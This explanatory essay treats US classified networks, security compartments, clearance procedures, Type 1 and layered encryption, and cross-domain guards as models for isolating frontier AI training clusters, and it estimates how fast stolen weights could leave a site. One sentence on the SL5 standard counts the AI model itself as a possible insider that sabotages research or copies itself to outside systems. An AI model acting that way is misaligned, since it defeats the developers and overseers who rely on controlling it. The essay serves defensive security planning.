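# Classified Networks and Air-Gapped Government Clouds as Models for Isolated AI Training

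## Isolated training and the government systems taken as models

Isolated training means training an AI model on computers that outside networks cannot reach. The United States government has isolated computers this way for decades. It runs secret and top secret networks for its armed forces and intelligence agencies, buys classified cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and runs nuclear weapons simulations on classified supercomputers at its weapons laboratories. People who plan the defence of AI companies now use all of these systems as models. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that President Trump has also directed agencies to guard frontier models (the most capable of their time) and the data centers behind them from foreign adversaries.

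### What a training run consists of

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Anyone who copies the final weights has the model. Training runs on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs. A frontier training cluster, as the term is used here, is a group of many thousands of accelerators linked together by a leading company.

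Companies seldom publish details of their training runs. Reflection AI, which gives its model away and so has little reason for secrecy, is an exception. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion weights. Pretraining, the main phase, used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days to process 23.8 trillion tokens, or word fragments. A later phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards success, lasted about four weeks and used roughly 10,500 GPUs for more than 100 million attempts.

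The GPUs need fast links because they must combine their results before the next training step can start. Inside a rack of 72, each of Reflection's GPUs could exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with its neighbours; between racks, each had a 400-gigabit connection. These links don't need the internet, so isolation doesn't affect them as long as the cluster sits on one site. However, Meta engineers Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) write in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs inevitably spreads over several buildings. A security perimeter would therefore have to enclose a campus.

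Hardware also fails often. Reflection's pretraining run stopped and recovered 103 times, each time resuming from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the working state of the training software. Each pretraining checkpoint took up 7.7 terabytes, and the system wrote one every 250 steps. During reinforcement learning, it wrote 14.5 terabytes every two steps. The system therefore writes new copies of the weights, the most valuable target for a thief, to storage throughout training. During reinforcement learning, the machines that ran the model rather than trained it also needed the current weights, and they took up about 80% of the job's resources.

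The weights alone are smaller than a checkpoint. At two bytes per number, Beam's weights take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and would pass through a single GPU's 400-gigabit-per-second connection in 20 seconds.

Data and code look fairly easy to isolate, at least for pretraining. Reflection prepared its training text in advance and copied it from Google's cloud to storage beside the cluster. It also froze its code before launch, although at least one fix went in mid-run. Reinforcement learning is harder to isolate. The model trained in disposable test environments spread over more than 20 clusters, two cloud providers and four regions, and it needed to download software packages while it worked. Reflection served many of those downloads from internal copies, but some traffic still went outside. Outside companies also handled the alerts and the performance traces. Two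 employees were always on call, in 24-hour shifts, and the hardware provider's staff fixed power faults. An isolated cluster would need internal substitutes for all of these services, and all of these people would need permission to work on it.

### What an attacker might want

The weights are the obvious target for theft. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains why a stolen copy is so much worse than an ordinary leak. To build an equivalent model from scratch, a rival needs computing power, data and the techniques the developer has accumulated. A thief with the weights needs only the architecture, meaning the layout into which the weights fit, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated costs under half a cent per thousand tokens. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture.

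Once a model is stolen, the developer still has the original but has no control over the copy. Its usage monitoring and blocks on dangerous requests run on its own servers, which the thief does not use, and no one can recall the file. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its time, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. What the thief has gained loses value only as better models arrive.

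An attacker might prefer to sabotage the model. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists poisoned training data among the major threats and notes that attacks on power and cooling can shut a site down. Poisoning worries defenders because the damage may go unnoticed. Meta's engineers faced a similar problem by accident when faulty machines silently corrupted numbers during a run on about 32,000 GPUs. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case the error was a large burst in 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion, and a saboteur would presumably choose something harder to detect. Isolation only partly protects against poisoning, because the training data has to be brought in from outside.

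Developers also have methods to protect, including the architecture, the training recipe and the research findings. RAND considers the architecture harder to guard than the weights because it is small. An engineer can memorize it, and many more people need to know it to do their jobs. An air gap can't stop them from taking that knowledge to another employer.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security specialists named after the top step of RAND's scale of security levels, makes the most demanding assumption about how strong an attacker a company should plan for. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. Its main case is a laboratory close to automating AI research itself, because states would then have reason both to steal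 the model and to stop a rival from having it. The standard also counts the AI model as a possible insider that might sabotage research or copy itself to outside systems, though the first draft has no measures aimed specifically at that.

### Classification levels and permission to see

The US government classifies information by how much harm its release would do. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, information is Confidential if its release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if "exceptionally grave". The level determines which networks may carry a document and which buildings may hold it.

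A clearance is the matching judgment about a person. It records that the government has investigated someone and finds that person eligible for information up to a given level. It does not entitle the holder to read anything in particular. The IT Law Wiki, summarising the same order, gives three conditions for access: eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the information. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines has no business in a Top Secret file about satellites, and the office that holds the file should refuse. (Some intelligence also sits in compartments, each with its own separate approval.)

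The distinction applies fairly well to AI companies. Passing a background check need not give an employee the ability to copy the weights, and RAND points out that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the full set of weights. An engineer can send questions to a model, for example, without having access to the weight file.

### Three meanings of "air gap"

People use "air gap" for at least three arrangements, and they protect against different things.

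In its plainest use, "air gap" describes a machine or small network with no links to others. TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* defines it as physical segregation, with no wired or wireless connection, so that a person must carry data across on something like a USB drive. Specialists still argue over the wording. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022), a mailing-list post about security rules for web certificates, quotes a proposal to add "or wirelessly" to a standard definition that mentioned only physical connection. NIST's glossary entry *logical perimeter* goes further and uses "air gap" for the place where a responsible person reviews output before it leaves.

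People also use "air-gapped" for closed networks that span a country or the world. These networks have no open connection to the internet, but their traffic may travel over lines shared with other users. Equipment at each site encrypts the data before it leaves, so anyone who taps the line can't read it. The separation depends on the encryption and on control of every site, since a careless or disloyal user at any site is already inside the network. Thiergart and colleagues use "air-gapped" this way for a company network joining several sites. They list as an open question whether long-distance links can be made safe enough against a state, even with several encryption devices in series.

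A cloud region can also be "air-gapped." A region is a group of data centers that runs a provider's services as one unit, with its own management systems. An air-gapped region is separated from the same provider's public cloud, but the thousands of machines inside it exchange data freely, and customers log in from elsewhere over a classified network. Such a region therefore usually relies on physical separation from the public cloud and on encryption to isolate its connections to users.

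To steal from a lone machine, a thief has to get into the room. On a wide network, any connected terminal with the right permissions may be enough. In a cloud region, the thief could also get in through the provider's administrators or its software updates.

### The government systems

Classified networks are the oldest of the models. SIPRNet carries information classified up to Secret for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War. JWICS carries Top Secret and compartmented intelligence. Both replaced parts of the Defense Data Network, which split from the early internet in 1983, and JWICS, at least, uses ordinary internet protocols and web pages. These networks are the best evidence of how well isolation holds up when many people in many places need access, though far fewer people need to read a training cluster's most valuable file.

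Classified clouds are isolated computing systems that commercial companies build and run for the government, so they are the nearest match for an AI developer in terms of who does the work. The Pentagon's requirements for a cloud that holds Secret data are called Impact Level 6, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to map them onto their own standard in later drafts. The most useful evidence from these clouds concerns the burdens of isolation: how a provider brings in updates, whom it hires, and how long its newest chips take to arrive.

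Of the government systems, those at the weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, are closest in hardware to an AI training cluster. Their supercomputers also consist of many processors joined by fast links and working on one problem. Staff from all three laboratories helped write NIST's security guidance for such machines, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025). Guo and Tomlinson base their analysis of AI data centers on that work and divide both kinds of facility into the same zones for computing, storage, access and management. The two differ most clearly in the access zone, because an AI data center often takes in outside data continually and may answer requests from the public, which gives an attacker more opportunities. A site used only for training would not need to answer public requests.

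### Three tests for a borrowed practice

A practice that works for the government may still be useless, unaffordable or illegal for an AI company. A company can judge this reasonably well by asking three questions.

One question to ask of any government practice is whether it would protect model weights. Classified systems mostly guard large numbers of documents that people must read, whereas weights are a single huge file that almost nobody has to read. RAND expects the size of frontier models to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. A rule about locking up paper may therefore do little to protect weights, while a cap on how much data can leave a room may be more useful for weights than it ever was for documents. The question also covers checkpoints and running copies, because a practice that guards only the finished model leaves most opportunities for theft open.

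Another question is whether isolation works at the size of a frontier cluster. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, will have about 1,037 megawatts of power capacity for its computing hardware in November 2026. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. These are estimates, and one site may host many jobs at once, but the growth is clear. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the projected 2026 capacity of xAI's Colossus 2 was equivalent to 1.4 million Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 100,000 for the leading sites in mid-2024. Guo and Tomlinson say that new AI data centers can dwarf the most powerful traditional supercomputers.

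The size of a training cluster affects its daily operation as well as its building. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, or about 80 a day. When every failure stopped the whole job for 10 minutes, only 44% of the time went into training; restarting just the affected part raised that to 80%. Software handles many of these faults without human help, but hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, and someone eventually has to replace faulty hardware. Searching or escorting people at the door costs little in an office with a few servers, but it could become a serious expense at this scale.

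Without government powers, a private company can build thick walls, inspect bags and refuse employees access to files, but it cannot classify its weights or grant security clearances. The power to classify belongs to federal officials, under rules that presidents have mostly set by executive order, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of private vetting, with interviews of the subject and references at the top tier. They call this the strongest approximation of government clearances that a private company can feasibly manage, but are unsure it would be enough against the attackers they have in mind. If it is not, a company would need a classified contract, an arrangement for sharing information with the government, or a new law.

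## Compartments and need-to-know since the 1940s

A compartment formalizes the need-to-know rule by giving a named body of information its own list of approved people. The United States built its first large compartments during the Second World War, for its work on the atomic bomb and codebreaking.

### Dividing up the atomic bomb

Compartmentalization is slightly older than the Manhattan Project, the Army's program to build the atomic bomb. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history from the National Counterintelligence Center, traces it to the civilian committee that took over uranium research in 1940 and required strict compartments and clearances for all employees. The Army took charge in 1942 and extended compartments from the laboratories to almost everything else. Under its regulations, people could have only as much information as their jobs required. They worked in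 small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work.

The Army also split up the physical work. It divided plant blueprints so that no recipient could learn much about the whole. It arranged for manufacturers to make an item in one place and assemble it in another. Plant managers spread their orders for raw materials over several suppliers to hide what the materials were for.

Research was harder to divide because the laboratories needed each other's results. In June 1943, General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, met Arthur Compton, who ran the nuclear reactor laboratory in Chicago, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They agreed that the two sites would exchange only data that helped both. The agreement named the people who could exchange it and excluded information about production reactors, weapons and schedules. For the most sensitive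 matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos itself much more openly. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he gave written material to anyone whose work it would improve, did not regulate conversation, and held a weekly colloquium on technical problems. Groves complained about the colloquium, and he and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians.

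The result was roughly this:

| Person | What they could learn | What the rules kept from them |
|---|---|---|
| Worker at the electromagnetic plant in Tennessee | Their own task, and sometimes a false account of the process and product | What the plant really made |
| Scientist in Chicago | Chicago's research, and what named colleagues could exchange with Los Alamos | Weapon work and schedules at Los Alamos |
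| Technician at Los Alamos | What their own work required | The colloquium |
| Scientist at Los Alamos | Much of the bomb's design | Engineering details from Chicago and Tennessee, and production schedules |
| Oppenheimer | All of Los Alamos, and sensitive Chicago matters through visits | Matters outside the exchange agreement, unless the Army made an exception |
| Groves | The whole project | Nothing |

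According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Even high rank did not give a person the right to enter. Until 1944 the project hid its spending in the Army's budget. When the spending grew too large to hide there, officials briefed seven leaders of Congress, and nearly all the other members had to approve the money without knowing what it was for.

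Enforcing all this took constant work. Night patrols at Los Alamos found about thirty unsecured documents a week. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) draws on the project's declassified history, which recorded more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 suspected cases of espionage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In one case, agents investigated why several Protestant ministers in the South were preaching about uranium 235 and traced the sermons to a harmless Bible college pamphlet.

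Many of the scientists hated the system. Leo Szilard, a physicist on the project, told Congress after the war that compartments had kept people from realising that enough uranium 235 could be produced for a bomb, and that this had delayed the work by eighteen months. Edward Condon decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful elsewhere. Groves called compartments "the very heart of security" and thought they made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. Szilard was a fierce critic, and his figure of eighteen months can't be checked. But Compton also worried about delays, and Groves's own scientific adviser, Richard Tolman, thought the rules for exchange between Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too tight. Compartments probably did hinder the work, though nobody can say how much.

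Compartments limit a single traitor to giving away a single part. Soviet agents recruited people at the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories, and some of them passed on considerable technical information, but those sites did not have the bomb design. The most useful information came from Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had arrived with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a substantial part of the technical knowledge of the bomb. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was also spying. Neither knew about the other, and Hall's material helped confirm what Fuchs had supplied. Army counterintelligence learned of the Los Alamos espionage only in late summer 1945, and British authorities did not arrest Fuchs until 1950.

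Fuchs had permission to work at the site where the parts came together. His case is an argument against relying on compartments, and partly a lesson about how much a single compartment should hold. Groves could divide factory work because a worker could run a machine without understanding the bomb, but he could not divide the design work nearly so finely without slowing it down. An AI company can likewise split up its research and code more easily than its weights.

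### Codebreaking and the growth of the compartments

Codebreakers had a different problem, because a decrypted message is useful only if someone acts on it, and acting on it may show the enemy that its code is broken.

Before Pearl Harbor, the United States shared decrypted Japanese messages with very few people. An internal CIA review (1977) describes a June 1941 agreement between Army and Navy intelligence that named only nine recipients. The commanders in Hawaii, who most needed the warning, were not on the list and did not regularly see the messages, and nobody combined the messages with information from other sources. The review blames the disaster "in no small measure" on this. The CIA was not a neutral judge, because it may owe its existence to Pearl Harbor, as the review mentions.

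In 1943 the War Department and Britain's codebreakers agreed on rules that let field commanders use decrypts without exposing the source (War Department, 1943). British decrypts of the most difficult enemy ciphers went out under the name Ultra. In each command that received them, normally only the commanding general, a personal representative and the senior intelligence and operations officers could read them, and they had to burn each message after acting on it. A commander who wanted subordinates to act had to write an ordinary order that gave no hint of the source. Nobody could attack a target that Ultra had revealed unless a reconnaissance mission had also gone out. The rules were the same in every theatre because a leak in one place could end access to the source everywhere.

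After the war the arrangement became permanent. Communications intelligence, or COMINT, became a formal compartment in 1946. TALENT followed in the mid-1950s for photographs from the U-2 spy plane, and in 1960 a presidential directive added KEYHOLE for satellites. Each new way of collecting intelligence brought in more people who needed the results. By 1977, 86% of CIA employees had access to COMINT and 60% to TALENT-KEYHOLE. One CIA office distributed 444,870 compartmented reports in 1975, more than four times the number of ordinary ones.

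A compartment that admits 86% of an agency keeps few secrets from colleagues, though it still keeps out everyone who has not gone through the extra approval. The smaller compartments admitted too few people. Some Navy programs gave the CIA so few places, known as billets, that managers rotated analysts through them. As a result, more people learned the secrets than the limit suggested. Some analysts elsewhere in government never asked for satellite photographs that would have helped them, because they did not know such photographs were available. The review also cites the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968. Most analysts didn't know the ship was there, so they had little reason to warn anyone about unusual North Korean naval activity.

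It is less clear how common such failures were. Of the 163 CIA employees who answered the review's questionnaire, 73% said they had never been denied codeword information. The more serious complaints came from interviews with people who worked closely with the compartments. They may have understood the system better, but they were also more likely to have run into its problems. The review proposed replacing all the compartments with one that would protect only sources and methods. Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA from 1977 to 1981, also planned to revise the system, but according to Richelson's *Out of the Black*, neither the Carter administration nor its successors carried out his plan.

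### How a person gains access today

Intelligence held in compartments is now called sensitive compartmented information (SCI). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, defines SCI in *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013) as intelligence that concerns or is derived from sources, methods or analytical processes and requires a formal system of access control. There may be 100 to 300 compartments and subcompartments, in about two dozen control systems. A compartment can hold information classified at Top Secret or lower, so SCI is not a level above Top Secret.

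Special access programs do the same for sensitive projects, such as a weapon under development. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2016) notes that both categories require stricter vetting than other classified information. The Department of Defense runs its own programs under its manual *DoDM 5205.07* (2025), which took effect in January.

The main rules on eligibility for SCI are in *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (ICD 704), which ODNI issued in 2008 and amended in June 2018. The Federation of American Scientists' list *Intelligence Community Directives*, which runs into 2025, includes no later amendment. An archived ODNI list of the same name still includes ICD 704 but carries a notice that all such policies are under review.

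Suppose a contractor wants to put an engineer on a satellite program.

An agency has to sponsor the engineer's request because the job requires access, usually under a contract the company already holds. If foreigners own or control the company, the agency may also need a finding that access serves the national interest, and the Director of National Intelligence must agree to that finding.

Investigators then examine the engineer's background. ODNI's *Personnel Security Investigative Standards for Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2018) ties these investigations to standards that apply across the federal government. DiMolfetta's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026) reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency is trying to shorten the checks from months to hours. The agency wants AI to make many very small decisions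 and then bring the results to a human.

An official called an adjudicator weighs the findings. ICD 704 requires the applicant to be a US citizen of sound judgment and unquestionable loyalty, whose close relatives are not open to pressure from a foreign power or from criminals. Some agencies add a polygraph test. Only the Director of National Intelligence or a designee can waive the citizenship requirement, and only for a compelling need. ICD 704 dropped an earlier rule that immediate family must also be citizens unless a senior official found a compelling need, although applicants with noncitizen relatives can still need extra processing (Federation of American Scientists, *DNI Directive Eases Clearance Restrictions on Foreign Ties*, 2008). An applicant can appeal a refusal but has no legal right to access.

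The engineer is now eligible but still can't see anything about the satellite. The office responsible for the compartment has to agree that the engineer needs that particular information. For special access programs, the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5205.07-V2* (2015) made nomination a separate formal process. A program may also have a fixed number of billets, and the engineer then has to wait for one.

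The engineer then receives a briefing, which the agencies call indoctrination. Under ODNI's *Glossary of Security Terms and Definitions* (2008), access requires both this briefing and a signed nondisclosure agreement. The security office records the approval in Scattered Castles, the intelligence agencies' shared database, which other agencies check when the engineer visits. The CIA had no comparable database in 1977, and no single office could confirm all the compartments an employee had joined. ODNI's *Reciprocity of Personnel Security Clearance and Access Determinations* (2022) covers how agencies accept each other's decisions. ICD 704 requires them to accept any decision that carries no exception or condition. This avoids a second investigation, but the engineer still needs a reason to enter another agency's compartment.

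While the access lasts, the engineer has to report foreign travel and close or suspicious contacts with foreigners, and the government keeps checking for new problems. When the job ends, a security officer takes the engineer off the list and holds a debriefing. The Black Vault's *Termination Secrecy Oath* reproduces an old form for this step, which a CIA officer signed on leaving TALENT-KEYHOLE. The engineer gets no new information after removal but still remembers the old, so the duty of secrecy continues.

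### The duty to share

The attacks of September 11, 2001 revived the argument over Pearl Harbor. The 9/11 Commission concluded in 2004 that agencies had failed to put together information they already held, and it partly blamed need-to-know. It objected that the rule assumes someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. That assumption is reasonable for a factory worker in Tennessee whose task someone else has planned, but much weaker for an analyst looking for a plot that nobody has yet identified. The commission wanted agencies to treat sharing as an obligation.

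ODNI turned this into policy in January 2009 with ICD 501. The directive distinguishes discovery, or learning that a report exists, from retrieving and reading it. An analyst who discovers a report can at least ask for it, which the analysts who had never heard of the satellite photographs could not do. Further guidance that May allowed agencies to exempt some information from discovery and established a process for settling disputes over access.

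ODNI's 2013 directive on protecting intelligence requires that even SCI be discoverable under ICD 501, but still makes need-to-know a condition for receiving the content. By then, leaks from 2010 onward had given agencies a new reason to be cautious. The directive makes an exception when there is an imminent threat to life and too little time for normal approval, generally less than 12 hours. The head of an agency can then give SCI to someone with no eligibility. The agency must disclose as little as it can and report the disclosure to the office that produced the information, normally within 24 hours.

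## SIPRNet and JWICS since 1983

Analysts today mostly search for compartmented reports on JWICS, the Top Secret network. Military staff and diplomats do much of their Secret work on SIPRNet. Both networks run over lines that also carry other users' data, so their isolation depends mainly on encryption.

### The Defense Data Network

The internet's main ancestor was the ARPANET, a Pentagon-funded research network. It split each message into addressed packets and passed them from one switching computer to the next. The Defense Communications Agency took over the ARPANET in 1975, but researchers kept using it. From 1971 to 1977, the military tested a network of the same type for its worldwide command system. The operational version grew from six sites in 1977 to 20 in 1981.

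In 1983 the Pentagon moved its unclassified traffic to a separate network, MILNET, and cut the direct connections to the ARPANET for security reasons. Gateways still relayed email between the two, so this first separation was incomplete.

MILNET became the unclassified part of the Defense Data Network, a group of worldwide networks that lasted until 1995. Its other three networks carried classified data: DSNET1 for Secret, DSNET2 for Top Secret and DSNET3 for compartmented intelligence. The National Security Agency (NSA) sponsored BLACKER, an encryption system meant to let different classification levels share one set of lines. In the 1990s SIPRNet replaced DSNET1, and JWICS replaced DSNET2 and DSNET3. MILNET became NIPRNet, which the Pentagon still uses for unclassified work.

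### Operators and users

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the successor to the Defense Communications Agency, runs the long-distance part of SIPRNet. The armed services mostly run the networks on their own bases. In 2004 and 2005 the Pentagon rebuilt the long-distance core for $877 million and connected almost 100 sites to it. NIPRNet and SIPRNet both run over this core, and encryption keeps them separate.

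SIPRNet looks much like an ordinary office network, with email and web pages. Pentagon addresses end in smil.mil and State Department addresses in sgov.gov. Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand also have some access. Press reports in 2010 put the number of people with access at roughly 2.5 to 3 million, but this probably included everyone whose clearance made them eligible, and the number with accounts must have been smaller.

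The Defense Intelligence Agency runs JWICS, mostly for the intelligence agencies, including parts of the FBI. The network carries documents, voice and video, partly by satellite, and senders can mark urgent packets for faster delivery. JWICS terminals sit in SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), which are rooms or buildings accredited for handling compartmented intelligence. SIPRNet terminals can sit in simpler secured offices, which gives intruders many more possible points of entry.

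Both networks have needed new equipment. The Defense Intelligence Agency began a large upgrade of JWICS in the early 2020s. In 2022 DISA announced it would develop a SIPRNet version of Thunderdome, its set of "zero trust" tools. These tools check the user and the device at each request, whereas older networks tended to allow requests from anything already inside.

### How a packet crosses a shared line

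Suppose an officer sends a Secret report from one base to another over a line that the Pentagon rents from a telephone company.

1. The officer's computer splits the report into packets and addresses them to a server at the second base. The data is still readable at this point. Engineers call this part of the network the plaintext side, or the red side.
2. A router passes each packet to an encryptor, a box at the edge of the site with one socket for readable data and another for encrypted data.
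3. The encryptor looks up which other encryptor guards the destination. It encrypts the whole packet, including the original addresses, and adds a code that will reveal any tampering. It then puts the result inside a new packet addressed to the other encryptor.
4. The new packet leaves on the ciphertext side, or black side, and crosses the telephone company's equipment like any other packet.
5. The second encryptor checks the code, throws away anything that fails, decrypts the rest and passes the original packets to the server.

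Engineers call the encrypted path a tunnel. The telephone company can see that two encryptors are exchanging packets, but it can't see the report being sent or the addresses of the computers behind the encryptors.

Some equipment instead encrypts a whole circuit, including the addresses, so each routing site along the way has to decrypt the traffic to find out where to send it next. Those sites therefore need the same protection as the two ends.

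The two encryptors must also share a secret key. Staff can load the same key into both in advance, or the encryptors can agree on one over the line with public-key cryptography, in which each sends a public value and keeps a related value private. Either way, the encryptors then use the shared key to encrypt the traffic with symmetric encryption, which is faster than public-key cryptography. An attacker who breaks the public-key step can work out the shared key without breaking the symmetric cipher.

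### Type 1 encryptors

Type 1 encryption uses equipment that the NSA has certified to protect classified traffic. The certification covers the equipment's design and construction as well as its algorithms, some of which are secret. A device typically erases its keys if someone tries to open it. The government tracks each device as a controlled item, and once staff have loaded the keys, they must guard it as carefully as the information those keys protect.

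A private company can't simply order Type 1 equipment for its own trade secrets. It needs a government sponsor, usually through a classified contract.

Encryptor speeds vary widely. General Dynamics' small TACLANE-Micro handles about 0.2 gigabits per second in both directions combined. The same company's TACLANE-10G handles about 10 gigabits per second each way, and the fastest Type 1 devices, such as Viasat's KG-142, serve 100-gigabit lines. That is ample for documents and video, but a single GPU in the Reflection AI cluster had a 400-gigabit connection to other racks, so encryptors between training sites could become a bottleneck. They would not slow a thief, however, since Beam's one terabyte of weights would cross a 100-gigabit line in 80 seconds.

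### Two layers of commercial encryption

The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified program also allows agencies to protect classified traffic with two layers of approved commercial products. An inner device encrypts each packet, and an outer device encrypts it again. The stretch between the two devices, called the gray network, carries data encrypted only once.

The NSA publishes the designs and a list of approved components, and customers must register the finished system with it. The two layers must be independent, and the simplest way to achieve this is to use products from different manufacturers. An attacker who exploits a software flaw in one product then still has to get through the other. Agencies can often buy and replace commercial products faster than Type 1 devices, but their staff have more hardware, certificates and settings to manage.

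An AI company could copy much of this arrangement without government permission, because the designs are public and the products are for sale. Doing so would not give the company NSA approval.

The layers' independence is also limited, because two manufacturers can write separate software for the same mathematical method. If someone finds a way to solve the mathematical problem behind that method, both layers may fail together.

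### Alarmed conduit

Classified data can also travel unencrypted if the cable is protected well enough. The government calls this a protected distribution system. It is useful where a cable leaves a secure room to pass through a corridor or run to another building on the same base.

The simpler kind of cable protection is a metal conduit with sealed joints, which staff inspect regularly for tampering. In an alarmed conduit, sensors detect the vibration when someone touches or moves the cable, often by monitoring light in a spare optical fibre. A guard then has to go and check, and the alarm is of little use unless the guard can get there before an intruder finishes.

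Conduit doesn't slow data down, so it could be attractive for the very fast links between buildings on a training campus. But the owner must control the whole route, and conduit is impractical across a country.

### What physical separation adds

Someone tapping an encrypted line can still see when two sites exchange data and roughly how much, and a sudden increase may hint at an upcoming military operation. Some encryptors can hide the pattern by sending a constant stream of meaningless data, but this uses up network capacity.

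An outsider can also cut the line or attack the routers that carry the encrypted packets. Encryption keeps the contents secret, but it can't keep the connection working. An outage outside the site might not matter much to a training cluster that only needs its internal links, but it is a more serious problem for a military headquarters in a war.

The secrecy of the contents depends on the keys and the people who handle them. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, and his spy ring lasted until 1985. A Soviet defector later said that the ring had let Moscow read more than a million messages. North Korea captured encryption machines aboard the *Pueblo* in 1968. Designers generally assume that an enemy may capture a machine, but encryption can't protect traffic from an enemy who also has the current keys. Newer systems can deliver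 keys electronically and change them more often, which gives spies fewer chances to photograph printed key lists.

Security depends as much on the computers at each end as on the encryption between them. Malware on an authorised terminal can send packets through the tunnel to other sites, and the encryptors will protect those packets like any others. Passwords and compartments would still limit which files the malware could reach, but it would already be past the barrier that keeps outsiders out.

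In 2008, someone plugged a thumb drive carrying Russian malware into a military computer. The malware spread to classified systems, some of which had no virus protection because they had no internet connection. It could prepare data for transfer to foreign computers, though the government has not said publicly whether any secrets got out. The Pentagon temporarily banned thumb drives and later created Cyber Command, partly in response.

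A physical air gap removes the outside line. An outsider has no encrypted traffic to watch or record, no encryptor to attack from a distance, and no use for a stolen network key. The attacker has to get a person, a device or a radio signal into or near the site. This is an advantage over SIPRNet and JWICS, but it would not have stopped the thumb drive, and it would not stop an authorised user from carrying files out, as happened in the best-known leaks from both networks.

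### Cross-domain devices

People on classified networks constantly need data from less secret ones, including weather forecasts, news, maps and software updates. They also have to send some results the other way, for example when a Top Secret source supports a Secret warning to troops. These transfers go through cross-domain devices, which connect networks at different classification levels and are supposed to pass only approved data.

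One type lets a person view several networks from a single desk without moving files between them. Another type, a transfer device often called a guard, moves files between networks. It might first check that a file has a permitted format, then take the file apart and rebuild it without hidden or unnecessary content. It also scans for malware and checks the classification label. For a transfer to a lower level, it may also search for forbidden words and hold the file until a person approves it.

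Some guards include a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A diode that points into a classified network lets updates in and prevents malware from sending data out through the same link. It can't detect malicious updates.

The NSA sets the requirements for these devices and has tightened them since 2018. Designers must now arrange several independent filters so that data has to pass through every one. Otherwise, a mistake in one filter could open the whole path.

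SIPRNet and JWICS are therefore not sealed, even when every encryptor works perfectly. They have a limited number of official openings, and their security depends partly on how well the checks there separate safe files from dangerous ones. This is difficult with documents, because an ordinary-looking sentence can reveal a source.

A guard could also cap outgoing data to slow the copying of model weights. At a total of one gigabyte a day, copying out a terabyte of weights would take almost three years, although compression would shorten that. Incoming data is harder to control, because a training cluster needs more text and code than people could review line by line.

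### Weak compliance

The rules for classified networks are strict, but sites don't always follow them. In December 2018 the Pentagon's inspector general reported on classified networks that held technical information about ballistic missile defence. Auditors visited five of 104 locations. They found users who logged in without the required second proof of identity, unlocked server racks, and unencrypted data on removable drives. One site had not fixed a software vulnerability that dated from 1990. The findings from these five sites can't be generalised to all 104.

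In April 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, published an audit of the Pentagon's networks in general. It found that the Pentagon had not completed seven of the 11 tasks it set itself in 2015 to improve its cybersecurity culture, years after the deadline. Under another plan, nobody was responsible for reporting progress on seven of the 17 tasks.

The Pentagon inspects sites and can disconnect one that puts the network at risk. In March 2024 it replaced its main inspection with one that focuses more on the weaknesses attackers use and less on overall compliance scores. An AI company that adopted the government's rules would also need outside inspections, because employees may leave locked racks open for convenience.

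### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA (2026) urged everyone who owns, operates or supplies national security systems, which include the classified networks, to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography, public-key methods that should withstand quantum computers. One new reason for the urgency was that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. The NSA and two other federal cyber offices addressed the discoveries in a joint statement the same day. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the statement described no "immediate and widespread threat".

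Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and they are withholding their methods.

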